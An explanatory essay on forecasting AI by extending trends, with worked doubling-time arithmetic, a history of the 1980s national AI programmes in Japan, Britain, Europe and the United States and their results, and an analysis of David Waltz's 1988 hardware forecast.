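# Forecasting AI by extending recent trends, with no breakthroughs assumed from national programmes

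## How the forecast is made and what it assumes

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to its past growth and extending the curve. In artificial intelligence, people use it to predict when machines will first have particular abilities, up to human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. A baseline forecast extends recent trends and does not count on a breakthrough from a national programme, meaning a large, government-directed research effort with stated technical goals and a deadline. Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community all ran such programmes in the 1980s, so forecasters of that decade had to decide whether to count on them.

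### Four steps

The forecaster first chooses an indicator, a measured quantity related to what AI can do, such as the computing power a dollar buys. The forecaster then fits a curve to the indicator's past growth and extends it into the future. The last step, which causes most of the difficulty, is to say what capability a given value of the indicator implies.

In chess all four steps went well. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the Elo ratings (a scale of playing strength) of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards. They extended the curve and concluded that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997, and one did. The last step needed hardly any judgement, because Kasparov had an Elo rating too. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, treat this success as an exception. They suggest that most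 other forecasters of AI did worse, perhaps because those forecasters tried to predict machine intelligence in general, for which nobody had a measure of progress.

Without a shared scale, the last step depends on opinion. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) imagine an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and finds the date from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. The trend is well tested, but the whole forecast depends on the expert's own judgement that this much computing power is enough for AI.

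They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that will reach the goal with enough people and money, and its progress is fairly predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. They compare it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture open since the nineteenth century. Most forecasters who start from Moore's law assume that grind will be enough.

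Twelve years later, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote that the relation between measurable quantities and general intelligence was still unclear, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of methods written for the research organisation RAND. They add that developers may tune a model to a popular test, so that its scores rise faster than its ability. Some indicators also have a maximum score, which limits how far a trend can continue. By their figures, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, so it cannot double from there.

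### The arithmetic of waiting

Many indicators in computing have grown roughly exponentially, which means by the same percentage each year. Write y0 for the indicator's value today, t for the number of years from now, and T for the doubling time, the time in which the indicator doubles. Then

y(t) = y0 · 2^(t/T)

After T years the exponent is 1 and the indicator has doubled, and after 2T years it has quadrupled. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the curve into a straight line, log2 y(t) = log2 y0 + t/T, which the forecaster can fit to the logarithms of past measurements. The line's slope is 1/T, the number of doublings a year, so its reciprocal is the doubling time in years. Some sources instead give growth as a yearly multiple g, which converts to a doubling time of T = 1/log2(g). Fourfold growth a year, for example, means a doubling time of six months.

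Now suppose that the capability in question needs the indicator to grow by a factor F. The wait is the t that solves y0 · 2^(t/T) = F · y0. The y0 cancels, and taking logarithms gives

t = T · log2(F)

In words, the wait is the number of doublings needed times the length of each.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years, and put the cost of a machine equal to one human brain at $10 million in 1985. He projected that $100 million would buy 10,000 such machines in 2025, or $10,000 each. That thousandfold fall in price takes almost exactly ten doublings, or forty years.

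The forecast is less sensitive to errors in F than to errors in T. Misjudging the needed computing power by a factor of two shifts the forecast by only one doubling time. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and with a four-year doubling time, a thousandfold disagreement shifts the forecast by about forty years.

An error in the doubling time, T, changes the forecast wait proportionally, and T depends on which years the forecaster fits. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, wrote in the mid-1980s that the number of gates (elementary logic circuits) on a chip had at first doubled every year from 1959, but only every eighteen months between 1973 and 1984. A forecaster would have expected thousandfold growth to take ten years based on the early period, or fifteen based on the later one.

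### Two assumptions that can fail separately

A baseline forecaster assumes that the indicator will keep growing as it has and that no national programme will produce a breakthrough. Either assumption can fail without the other. Growth may slow even if no programme produces a breakthrough, or it may hold steady until a programme speeds it up.

It is hard to test the assumption that a trend will continue, because a fitted trend doesn't show what causes the growth. Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law a non-causal model for this reason. They suggest imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held. They think Moore's law does rather well on this test, though perhaps only in a free market, and they note that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. So predicting that a trend will continue can mean assuming that many institutions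 will carry on as before.

Public funding is one of those institutions, and the no-breakthrough assumption allows for government spending on AI. For example, the US National Science Foundation funded a study by the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) of the equipment AI researchers needed. SRI's *Equipment for Artificial Intelligence Research* proposed a two-year project to build a prototype with a vehicle, an arm and a vision system. Whatever grants like this one added to progress is already included in the past measurements, and therefore in the fitted doubling time. A baseline forecaster expects such support to go on, so if a government withdrew it and growth slowed, the continuity assumption would have failed.

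The trend also includes older national programmes once their results have reached the data, so a forecaster who adds a bonus for the usual run of government projects counts their contribution twice. The baseline forecast leaves out only a programme that causes a step change, meaning a jump above the trend or a lasting change in its slope that past data do not predict.

### What leaving out a programme can cost

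Suppose the forecaster leaves a programme out and it succeeds after all. If it delivers a one-off gain of factor k, the indicator has only F/k left to grow, and the wait becomes

T · log2(F/k) = T · log2(F) − T · log2(k)

If a programme multiplies the indicator by k, the forecast date comes forward by T · log2(k), where T is the indicator's doubling time. This holds however distant the date was, provided the gain arrives early enough. A programme has the same effect if it leaves the indicator unchanged but finds a method that needs only 1/k as much of it.

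If the programme instead multiplies the growth rate by r, the doubling time falls from T to T/r, and the wait falls from T · log2(F) to T · log2(F)/r. The saving is a fixed share of the original wait, so it grows with the distance to the goal.

Take an invented indicator that doubles every year and must grow 1,024-fold. Since 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, the wait is 10 years. A one-off eightfold gain supplies three of the ten doublings at a stroke and makes it 7. Doubling the growth rate, to two doublings a year, makes it 5. Nearer and more distant goals give a different ranking:

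| Growth needed | Baseline wait | With a one-off eightfold gain | With a doubled growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 5 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,024-fold | 10 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 1,048,576-fold | 20 years | 17 years | 10 years |

These figures assume that the faster growth starts at once, which makes the wait too short, since a programme first has to hire people and build machines. If the rate doubles only after four years, the indicator completes four of its ten doublings in that time and the other six in the next three years. The total wait is then 7 years, the same as with the eightfold jump.

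Leaving out national programmes is a much safer simplification when the underlying trend is fast, because missing a jump then throws the forecast off by less time. If a forecaster misses an eightfold gain, the error is twelve years with Solomonoff's four-year doubling time, but only eighteen months with a doubling time of six months. Six months is the slow end of the range that Sarma and colleagues give for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in leading systems since 2010.

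Both assumptions can be wrong and the forecast date still right. In the invented case, suppose the doubling time lengthens from twelve months to about seventeen, while a programme contributes its eightfold gain. That gain is equivalent to three of the ten doublings needed, and the remaining seven take ten years at the slower pace, as forecast. A correct date therefore doesn't show that either assumption held, so each is worth checking separately.

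### Forecasts, targets and conditions

A programme target, the performance that a national programme promises by a certain date, can look like a forecast because both consist of a capability and a year. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a textbook chapter on business forecasting, warns that people often confuse forecasts with goals. It defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information, and goals as what one would like to happen. When the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wrote in *Strategic Computing* (1983) that it "plans to create" a new generation of machine intelligence technology, it was announcing an intention. A reader who copies such an intention into a timeline turns it into a prediction, usually one that is not based on a measured trend.

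Forecasting and planning can overlap. Gaines observed that anyone planning a programme like Japan's does "both predictive and normative technological forecasting", where normative forecasting starts from the result people want and works back to what they must do. A prediction can also become a plan. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Moore's curve predicted progress in chips so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it for a formal industry roadmap. Chipmakers then had a published schedule to keep to, and their efforts to meet it may explain some of the later agreement between the curve and actual chips.

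Under the textbook definition, a forecast must use "all the available information", including knowledge of coming events. A forecaster with good reason to expect that a programme will succeed therefore cannot ignore it and still call the result a best guess. The forecaster can still make a conditional forecast that the indicator will reach a given value in a given year if recent growth continues and no programme breaks through. Armstrong and colleagues count conditional statements as real predictions, though narrower ones. One of their examples is that a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment, which leaves open whether anyone will build it.

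The forecast assumes no breakthroughs from national programmes. If one occurs, the forecast no longer applies, so it can't be counted as wrong. If "breakthrough" is vaguely defined, forecasters can excuse a miss by calling almost any surprise a breakthrough. They can avoid this by defining the term in advance, for instance as a programme's machine that beats the extended curve by a factor of eight.

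An unconditional forecast averages the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the eightfold gain in the invented case has a probability of 10%, and the plain trend holds otherwise, the average wait drops from 10 years to 9.7. If the doubled growth rate has the same probability, the average drops to 9.5. Corrections this small are a decent argument for leaving out unlikely breakthroughs, but the argument depends on the probability being low. At 50%, the averages are 8.5 and 7.5 years.

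Policymakers may find the conditional version more useful. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials can learn little from a probability alone about whether a particular decision would change it, and they want forecasters to work out how timelines shift under different investment or diplomatic choices.

### Why forecasters use the method

The obvious alternative is to ask experts for a date, but that has gone badly. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 dated predictions of AI from a collection covering 1950 to 2012. Over a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's. Experts tend to do poorly where they get no feedback, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out whether they were right. Armstrong and colleagues also note that results are often better when experts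 design a simple model and its answer is used in place of their own.

Trend extrapolation is about as simple as a forecasting model gets. Readers can see the data, the doubling time and the needed growth factor, so a critic who disagrees with one of them can substitute another and recompute the date. The forecast can also be checked long before that date. An indicator that is forecast to double every year should reach eight times its starting value after three years. If it has reached only four times, a ten-year forecast is in doubt with seven years left. This early check tests only the indicator's growth. The assumption that a 1,024-fold increase will bring the capability can't be tested until the indicator has grown by nearly that much.

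Forecasters also value the method because it is hard to distort with hopes or fears. An enthusiast who wants an earlier date has to change a number where others can see it. The doubling time has to fit measurements, but the needed factor is easier to change because it may rest on little besides opinion. With a doubling time of one year, a forecaster can bring human-level machine intelligence ten years closer just by assuming that it takes a thousandth of the computing power.

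## The national programmes of the 1980s and what they delivered

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and draw inferences. Britain and the United States launched large programmes in 1983, and the European Community had one by early 1985. A forecaster who believed the official promises would have expected reasoning machines by the early 1990s, however slow recent progress had been.

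The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared the foreign programmes in *Information Technology R&D* (1985) and concluded that their success "remains undetermined". It estimated the cost of the British, French and Japanese programmes at between half a billion and several billion dollars each over the first five years, and noted that companies usually had to match the public money they received.

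### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Engineers counted four earlier generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to chips with hundreds of thousands of transistors. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted the fifth to consist of machines that reason. Its designers combined parallel processing, in which a computer carries out many steps at once, with logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules as logical statements and the computer works out what follows from them. They hoped the resulting machines would draw inferences from huge stores of knowledge at great speed.

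*The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) reports that the Japanese government planned to contribute about $450 million and expected industry to match or double that. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982 with researchers from eight electronics firms and two national laboratories. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that everyone but himself be under thirty-five. When his hardware committee proposed to build the first prototype in two years, which its members already thought reckless, he told them to try for a year and a half.

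The Fifth Generation project's public goals were mostly abilities, such as understanding speech. MITI also ran a separate supercomputer project, begun in January 1982, which aimed for ten billion arithmetic operations a second rather than machine intelligence.

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that by its end the project had received ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. At the June 1984 rate of 231 yen to the dollar, the same sum is $234 million, about half of what the government had announced. The dollar total is close to the plan only because the yen had since risen a great deal.

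The Fifth Generation project was also small compared with Japan's total spending on computing research. The Office of Technology Assessment put all Japanese research and development in software and computer systems, public and private, at ¥164.6 billion in 1980. The project averaged about ¥5.4 billion a year, roughly 3% of that. Nobody should have expected its funding alone to change the pace of progress, though a small team can still find an idea that everyone else has missed.

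### The dispute over Japan's chances

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, helped pioneer expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. He and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, argued that national wealth would come to depend more on knowledge than on land or capital, so a country with mass-produced reasoning machines would gain an advantage in every industry. They compared the AI of the day to the motor car of 1890, which was hand-built and awkward but recognisably a car, and compared Japan to Henry Ford. They thought even partial success would leave Japan far ahead, and they urged the United States to respond at once.

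Feigenbaum and McCorduck rated Japan's chances highly mostly because the country had few natural resources and a well-educated population, its leaders had a clear idea of the future, and its pride was at stake. These are good reasons to expect a great effort, but much weaker reasons to expect that effort to make a computer understand speech. In the terms that Armstrong and colleagues later used, Feigenbaum and McCorduck were counting on "grind" where the project may have needed "insight". They did report doubts inside ICOT, where a minority of researchers came from firms that expected an international embarrassment.

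Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the Japanese goals were unrealistic. Edward Edelson, science editor of the *Daily News*, contrasted Schwartz's view with Feigenbaum's in an April 1983 article that rbielak transcribed in *Blast from the past*. Schwartz told Edelson that artificial intelligence was possible "over the next couple of centuries". But he agreed with Feigenbaum that American research was fragmented, and that the leading machines of the future would probably be Japanese unless Americans got organised.

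Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. Much of his review is about whether anyone should want such machines, but he also argued against the forecast, using the field's record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, had written that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that in the "visible future" their range would match that of the human mind. Twenty-five years later the Japanese were announcing much the same thing as a goal. Weizenbaum thought the difficulty of reaching it depended on the meaning of words like "understanding". He thought there was little left to do if the words were used as loosely as Simon and Newell had used them, but that the prospects of full success were very dim if they had their ordinary meaning.

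He then gave his own forecast, treating hardware separately from intelligence. He expected "remarkable hardware in the coming decade, but nothing radically in advance of American designs".

According to evidence from the Office of Technology Assessment, Japanese firms were extremely good at refining existing designs. They had turned a 16K memory chip into a 64K one within two years, and Fujitsu and Hitachi had recently built supercomputers that ranked among the world's fastest. Japan was weaker in original research. Its own Science and Technology Agency listed fifteen basic discoveries in genetics and computing and credited Japan with two. Given that record, Weizenbaum's respect for the engineering and doubt about the rest were reasonable in 1983.

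### Britain, Europe and an American consortium

Britain's Alvey programme was named after John Alvey, head of research and development at British Telecom, whose committee reported in 1982. In April 1983 the government told Parliament it would support research costing about £350 million over five years (Hansard, 1983). The committee had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some projects, but ministers set the share at 50% for all industrial work. They feared that companies with little of their own money at stake would lose interest and that the research would drift away from what industry needed.

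In a Lords debate the following January, a speaker said that the Japanese launch had "marked a new epoch in IT" (Hansard, 1984). He described Alvey's aim as a large gain in efficiency and productivity in industries that depend on information. That aim is of little use for forecasting AI because it includes no dates for specific machine capabilities.

The Alvey programme was scheduled to end in June 1988, according to Keliher's *Policy-making in information technology* (1987). It became known for how it organised research. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* credits it with getting universities, government and competing companies to work together after years of hostility, and with luring leading scientists back to Britain. Industry supplied almost half of the budget, which the magazine puts at $630 million. Better cooperation may well speed up later research, but it is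 not the same as producing the machines that people feared Japan would build.

The European Community's programme, ESPRIT (the European Strategic Program for Research in Information Technology), had a similar purpose. The Community's ten member countries wanted to keep up with the United States and Japan by sharing long-range research that no single country would fund adequately. Every project had to include researchers from at least two countries. Like Alvey, ESPRIT set a goal for European industry but no level of machine performance that forecasters could test.

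American computer companies responded to Japan by setting up a consortium to share research, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Because it was a private venture and not a state programme, a baseline forecaster would treat it like any other company laboratory and assume that its work was part of the trend.

### The American plan

The US government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its planners used the Japanese project to win money from Congress. In October 1983 DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, with annual spending rising from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986. Spending totalled over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks.

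DARPA wanted to advance several layers of technology together. The bottom layer was chips and the services for making them. The next was parallel computers, which would run programs for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. The top layer was three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle. The planners expected the applications to "pull" the other layers along, because each application would require specific abilities by specific dates.

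A story in the plan, from a recent war, shows what the planners hoped to gain from expert systems. Four aircraft approached a radar in a tight group and then split in four directions. The radar's computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it lost all four. Programmers took several days to fix the fault because they had to write new software at home and fly it to the front. The planners thought that with an expert system, somebody could simply change the rule.

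DARPA wanted computers that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. As Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains, the planners set many of their benchmarks to suit the three applications. They worked back from what a pilot or a commander would need, so the targets are weak evidence of how fast speech recognition had been improving.

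DARPA's target for expert systems was 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second, so DARPA was asking for fifteen times as many rules at 120 to 240 times the speed. That increase in speed is about seven or eight doublings, which would take between ten and twelve years if each took eighteen months, as Gaines found for the number of gates on a chip. The comparison is rough, since gates and rules are different things, but it suggests that the speed target was not far from what a trend forecaster might have expected anyway. The breakthrough would have to come in writing 30,000 rules and getting them to work together.

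### Why the expert systems did not scale

*Strategic Computing: DARPA and the Quest for Machine Intelligence* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of what happened. The essayist Gwern quotes it at length in *ARPA and SCI* but disagrees with part of its explanation. All three agree that much of the hardware was built. DARPA had wanted a one-gigaflop machine, capable of a billion arithmetic operations a second, by 1992. Engineers reached that speed and later built machines thousands of times faster, but the expert systems had no use for the extra speed.

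Part of the trouble was that writing rules took so much labour. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the early 1970s, took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Few people could do the work, because it meant interviewing specialists and turning their habits of thought into rules. John McDermott, who built an expert system for the computer maker DEC, told Edelson that the United States had only 50 to 100 such "knowledge engineers". All of them working full-time would have needed about thirteen to twenty-five years to write 30,000 rules.

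Practitioners' working estimate was much more hopeful, at one hour per rule, according to Edelson's article as rbielak transcribed it. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about fifteen person-years. MYCIN's rules had taken closer to eighty hours each. The estimate is probably lower because it covers only getting a rule out of an interview. The builders then had to keep repairing the system, since most experts had never thought about all the assumptions behind their decisions. Feigenbaum hoped that computers would eventually interview the experts, but he expected this to take many years, and even the Japanese had not made it a goal.

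DARPA responded by hiring two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop a generic expert system that could serve all the applications. But more efficient interviewing would have solved only part of the problem, because the conclusion of one rule can trigger another, so each new rule may interact with every existing rule. A system of 475 rules contains about 113,000 possible pairs, and one of 30,000 rules contains about 450 million. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find those that do. Frederick Hayes-Roth, a specialist in these systems, wrote in 1992 that the field still lacked a theory of how to organise knowledge so that a system could grow and people could still follow what it was doing.

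Rules also had to be connected to the world. A vehicle might have a rule to slow down near the edge of the road, but another program has to find that edge in the camera image. If that program gets the edge wrong, the reasoning that follows is useless, no matter how fast it runs.

DARPA's planners had foreseen that moving from laboratory models to real systems could bring surprises, so they required each application to test the technology at a realistic scale. The tests exposed the problem, but nobody knew how to fix it.

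Four years into the programme, expectations were falling. Schwartz, who had been sceptical in 1983, took charge of DARPA's computing office in November 1987 and prepared to end both companies' contracts. People with every reason to defend expert systems came to similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that Schwartz was simply making his own prediction come true. Hayes-Roth, who insisted that expert systems had earned a permanent place in industry, wrote in 1993 that the current generation "had no hope" of producing robust, general, human-like intelligence. Even Feigenbaum conceded that the first products had been narrow, brittle and isolated.

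### The vehicle and its demonstrations

DARPA's autonomous land vehicle weighed eight tons and had to follow a road in Colorado using a camera. Its vision system could tell the pavement from the dirt on the shoulders, but it was confused when heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. Tree shadows, repair patches and, in autumn, low sun glittering on polished pebbles in the surface also caused trouble. The system might find the edge of the road in one test and miss it in the next.

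Repairs to the vehicle led to new faults. Early in 1986 the engineers gave the camera a mount that turned to follow bends in the road, and the vehicle veered from side to side until it left the road. They fixed the software, then found that the forty-pound camera stripped the mount's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly.

The public demonstrations made matters worse. In passages that Gwern quotes, Roland and Shiman describe how the contractor, Martin Marietta, concentrated on passing each scheduled milestone at the expense of more general abilities. Its method treated the ground as flat. Another company on the project, ADS, wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so ADS couldn't even test it in a parking lot. A forecaster who counted milestones would have overestimated progress toward a vehicle that could drive itself, because much of the progress was only toward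 passing the next demonstration.

Gwern sees the failed vehicles as direct ancestors of DARPA's later driverless car races, the Grand Challenge, which helped start the modern self-driving industry. That seems right, but DARPA had promised the vehicles for the early 1990s, so anyone who relied on its schedule would still have got the date wrong.

### What DARPA got for its money

The programme had some successes, mostly in its supporting technology. One was MOSIS, which made experimental chips. A researcher or student could email a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars, because MOSIS combined many designs in one production batch. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. Designers of new parallel computers relied on it, and it also helped in the development of early graphics processors and MIPS, an influential design for simpler and faster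 processors.

In 1983 it was far from obvious that anyone could build, program and sell a parallel computer with thousands of weak processors. DARPA backed several attempts, including the Connection Machine, which came out of MIT. Its maker, Thinking Machines, eventually failed, and today's computers look quite different, but Gwern counts the investment as a big success because it showed that the approach worked.

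Speech recognition also improved, through statistical methods rather than hand-written rules. The systems that worked combined hidden Markov models, which estimate the most probable sequence of words behind a sequence of sounds, with counts of how often particular words follow one another. According to Gwern, these were the first speech recognisers of any practical use.

The US military used a planning program called DART to organise transport and supplies for the first Gulf War. Roland and Shiman write that it saved the Defense Department more than the whole of Strategic Computing had cost. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that within months DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. Reis was not a neutral judge, and Gwern remarks that the figure may only reflect how expensive wars are, how inefficient the military's planning was, or how little anyone had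 invested in AI. DART was still useful, and Roland and Shiman cite it, along with naval battle management, as evidence that expert systems did well at planning. Planners could state such problems in symbols, without a camera, whereas the land vehicle depended on computer vision, which did not improve fast enough for the vehicle to reach its goals.

Japan's results were similar. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the Japanese researchers for showing that logic could serve as a single, efficient framework for designing machines and software together, and for their enormous gains from parallelism. He opened the report by describing his own dealings with the researchers so that readers could take them into account. Another evaluator, Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, had spent a year at ICOT on a grant. Both men knew the work well enough to judge its technical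 merit, but they may have been generous.

Neither achievement that Bibel praised is a machine that can hold a conversation. The project was also a commercial failure. A decade later, Roland and Shiman judged that it had contributed substantially to Japan's computing infrastructure but had not put the country ahead of the United States. This is close to what Weizenbaum had predicted.

### Bad connections or bad timing

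Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". DARPA's managers were trying to build a system, which is not much use unless its parts work together. They developed some excellent components but could not connect them. Much of Roland and Shiman's account concerns the people in charge, and they think that staff turnover and political interference may have disrupted a plan that needed careful coordination. They advise developing a broad range of capabilities and leaving others to combine them.

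Gwern thinks DARPA's managers hardly mattered. He thinks expert systems and driverless vehicles failed because the problems were too hard for the methods and computers of the time, and reorganising the agency would not have changed that. The neural networks that later learned to handle roads and shadows needed computers thousands of times faster and datasets thousands of times larger than those of the 1980s. He argues that an agency like DARPA can speed up a technology only when it is nearly ready.

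The two accounts are closer than they look. Roland and Shiman write that the programme "went where the technology allowed", and concede that technology seems to have driven their story. Their sources may have biased them slightly toward this view. DARPA commissioned the history and later withdrew its support, they never got full access to the records, and the veterans they interviewed wanted them to write about technology and leave out people and politics.

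On expert systems, the evidence favours Gwern's view. Private companies also failed to get general intelligence from hand-written rules, even though they had different managers, strong commercial reasons to succeed and, in later years, much faster computers. If poor coordination at DARPA had been the main obstacle, somebody else should have got further.

His explanation, that "the time was not ripe", is much easier to apply in hindsight. Large parallel computers were also unproven in 1983, yet DARPA's investment in them succeeded. A forecaster at the time needed a way to tell which technologies were nearly ready, and the explanation doesn't provide one if failure is the only sign that a technology wasn't ready.

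Gwern suggests asking in advance whether a method keeps improving as people give it more computing power and data. Expert systems would have done badly on this test by 1987. Faster computers could run the rules more quickly but couldn't write new ones, and each added rule made the system harder to understand. DARPA could have hit its target of 12,000 rules a second and still had no machine worth calling intelligent. A forecaster who trusted that target was therefore inferring ability from computing speed, just as one who extended a trend was.

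## Forecasts made in the 1980s by extending trends

Very few people in the 1980s put a date on human-level machine intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, found only three such forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in one collection. He thinks the failure of earlier predictions had made researchers cautious, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems with narrow commercial uses. Three forecasts are far too few to judge how good the decade's forecasters were, but the surviving forecasts can still be examined to see which trends each person extended and whether the date depended on a national programme.

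Governments also wanted more practical predictions. The National Research Council's *Applications of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Risk and Improve Effectiveness* (1983), a study for the US Army, devotes more than half of its numbered pages to an appendix by R. N. Nagel on the state of the art and predictions for robotics and AI. *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Brady, Gerhardt and Davidson, 1984) reprinted the appendix. The study was meant to choose and rank applications, so a list of what would soon work was more useful to the Army than a forecast of the year in which a machine would match a person.

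David Waltz estimated when computers could match the brain, and he showed his calculations. He was a professor of computer science at Brandeis University and a senior scientist at Thinking Machines, the company that made the Connection Machine. His essay appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It gives two dates for the hardware, one based on a programme target and the other on past prices, and comparing them shows how much a national programme could change a forecast.

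### Waltz's two dates

Waltz took his figures for the brain's computing power from Jacob Schwartz, the sceptic who had just taken over DARPA's computing office. By Schwartz's estimates, the brain was about twenty million times as powerful as a Connection Machine, which could carry out 3.6 × 10^12 bits of calculation a second. Multiplying the two gives 7.2 × 10^19 bits a second for the brain.

He set a budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day. A Connection Machine cost about $4 million, so the budget would buy five, which could be connected for more power. Together they could process 1.8 × 10^13 bits a second, which was too little by a factor of four million.

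To estimate when that gap would close, Waltz used the target of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years. If every decade brought the same increase, he wrote, $20 million would buy a computer with the brain's processing power by 2012. His own numbers imply a slightly earlier date, 2009. A four-million-fold gain takes 22 doublings, and a thousandfold gain per decade is almost exactly one doubling a year, so the gain would take 22 years from 1987. Waltz may have allowed himself a few years' margin.

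He based his forecast for memory on past prices. Schwartz estimated the brain's capacity at 4 × 10^16 bytes. Two gigabytes, the most that a Connection Machine could hold, cost roughly $1 million, so enough memory to match the brain would have cost about $20 trillion, or ten times the US national debt at the time. But the price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, the cost would drop to $20 million after six tenfold falls, or thirty years. He therefore gave 2017 as the date for a computer "with the potential to match human intelligence".

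Both calculations divide a gap by a rate of growth, but they rest on very different evidence. For memory, Waltz had 35 years of data and needed the pattern to hold for another 30. His rate for processing came from DARPA's promise of a thousandfold gain in ten years, and he needed that rate to last for 22. Even if DARPA had met its target, nobody had promised a second thousandfold gain in the following decade.

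### Taking out the programme target

Elsewhere in the essay, Waltz uses past data to estimate how fast the cost of processing would fall. Memory had become cheap because manufacturers made huge numbers of identical chips. The first chips of a new design are expensive because many are faulty and the maker has to recover its development costs, but the price drops as production grows. A massively parallel computer contains thousands of identical processors, so Waltz expected the cost of processing power to fall as fast as the cost of memory.

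A tenfold fall every five years is a hundredfold fall per decade, a tenth of the gain that DARPA was aiming for. At the hundredfold rate, the four-million-fold gap takes 33 years to close. Counting from 1987, Waltz could therefore have made a baseline forecast of 2020 for processing, eleven years later than the date implied by DARPA's target.

He had a reason to expect faster progress in processing. By his account, the Connection Machine was probably already the fastest computer in the world, even though its builders had not yet used the exotic materials and extreme miniaturisation that had sped up conventional computers. This is a decent argument for a rapid catch-up during the first decade, but a builder can only adopt an existing technique once. If the thousandfold gain lasts for ten years and processing then follows the memory trend, the remaining factor of 4,000 takes another 18 years,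 which gives a date of 2015.

Removing the programme target from Waltz's forecast changes the date for the whole machine much less than the date for its processors. A computer needs both processing and memory. In Waltz's version memory is the last to become affordable, in 2017, while without the target processing is last, in 2020. The target therefore brings the complete machine forward by only about three years. Waltz added in a footnote that disks and other mass storage would hold a brain's worth of data at an affordable price well before 2017. If disks were fast enough, memory would no longer cause the delay, and the target would bring the complete machine forward by more than three years.

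Even with the target removed, Waltz's forecast relies partly on the national programme, because it starts from a machine that DARPA had backed. He estimated that the Connection Machine cost about a twentieth as much as conventional supercomputers for the same performance. If he had started from a conventional machine, $20 million would have bought a twentieth of the power, and the wait at the memory rate would have been about six and a half years longer, until 2026 or 2027. It is hard to say how much of this gain is due to DARPA, since the idea came out of MIT and somebody else might have paid to develop it.

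Waltz thought the move to parallel computers was coming anyway, for economic reasons. Conventional computers did one thing at a time, so the only way to speed them up was to make each step faster. That meant packing circuits closer together, because signals can't travel faster than light, and densely packed circuits need elaborate cooling. Doubling the speed usually more than doubled the price. With a parallel machine, a designer could double the number of processors for less than twice the price, because they would share the same disks and power supplies. If Waltz was right, a careful forecaster could have predicted this step change without trusting any government's promises.

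Waltz's employer sold parallel computers, so a reader in 1988 might have discounted his enthusiasm for them. But most of his reasons were about physics and manufacturing, and an outsider could check those.

### How much computing a brain needs

Waltz's processing date could shift by about a decade if a forecaster doubted the programme target, and by much more if they doubted his estimate of the brain.

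In the same issue of Daedalus, W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, made his own guess at how much memory human-like intelligence requires and how quickly it must be read. He put human knowledge at about 10^9 bits and assumed that a realistic system would need ten times that space to store it. He also guessed that thinking involves going through large parts of this memory several times a second, which means reading about 10^11 bits a second. A Connection Machine with 65,536 processors could read at that rate, while a conventional computer could reach at most a thousandth of it.

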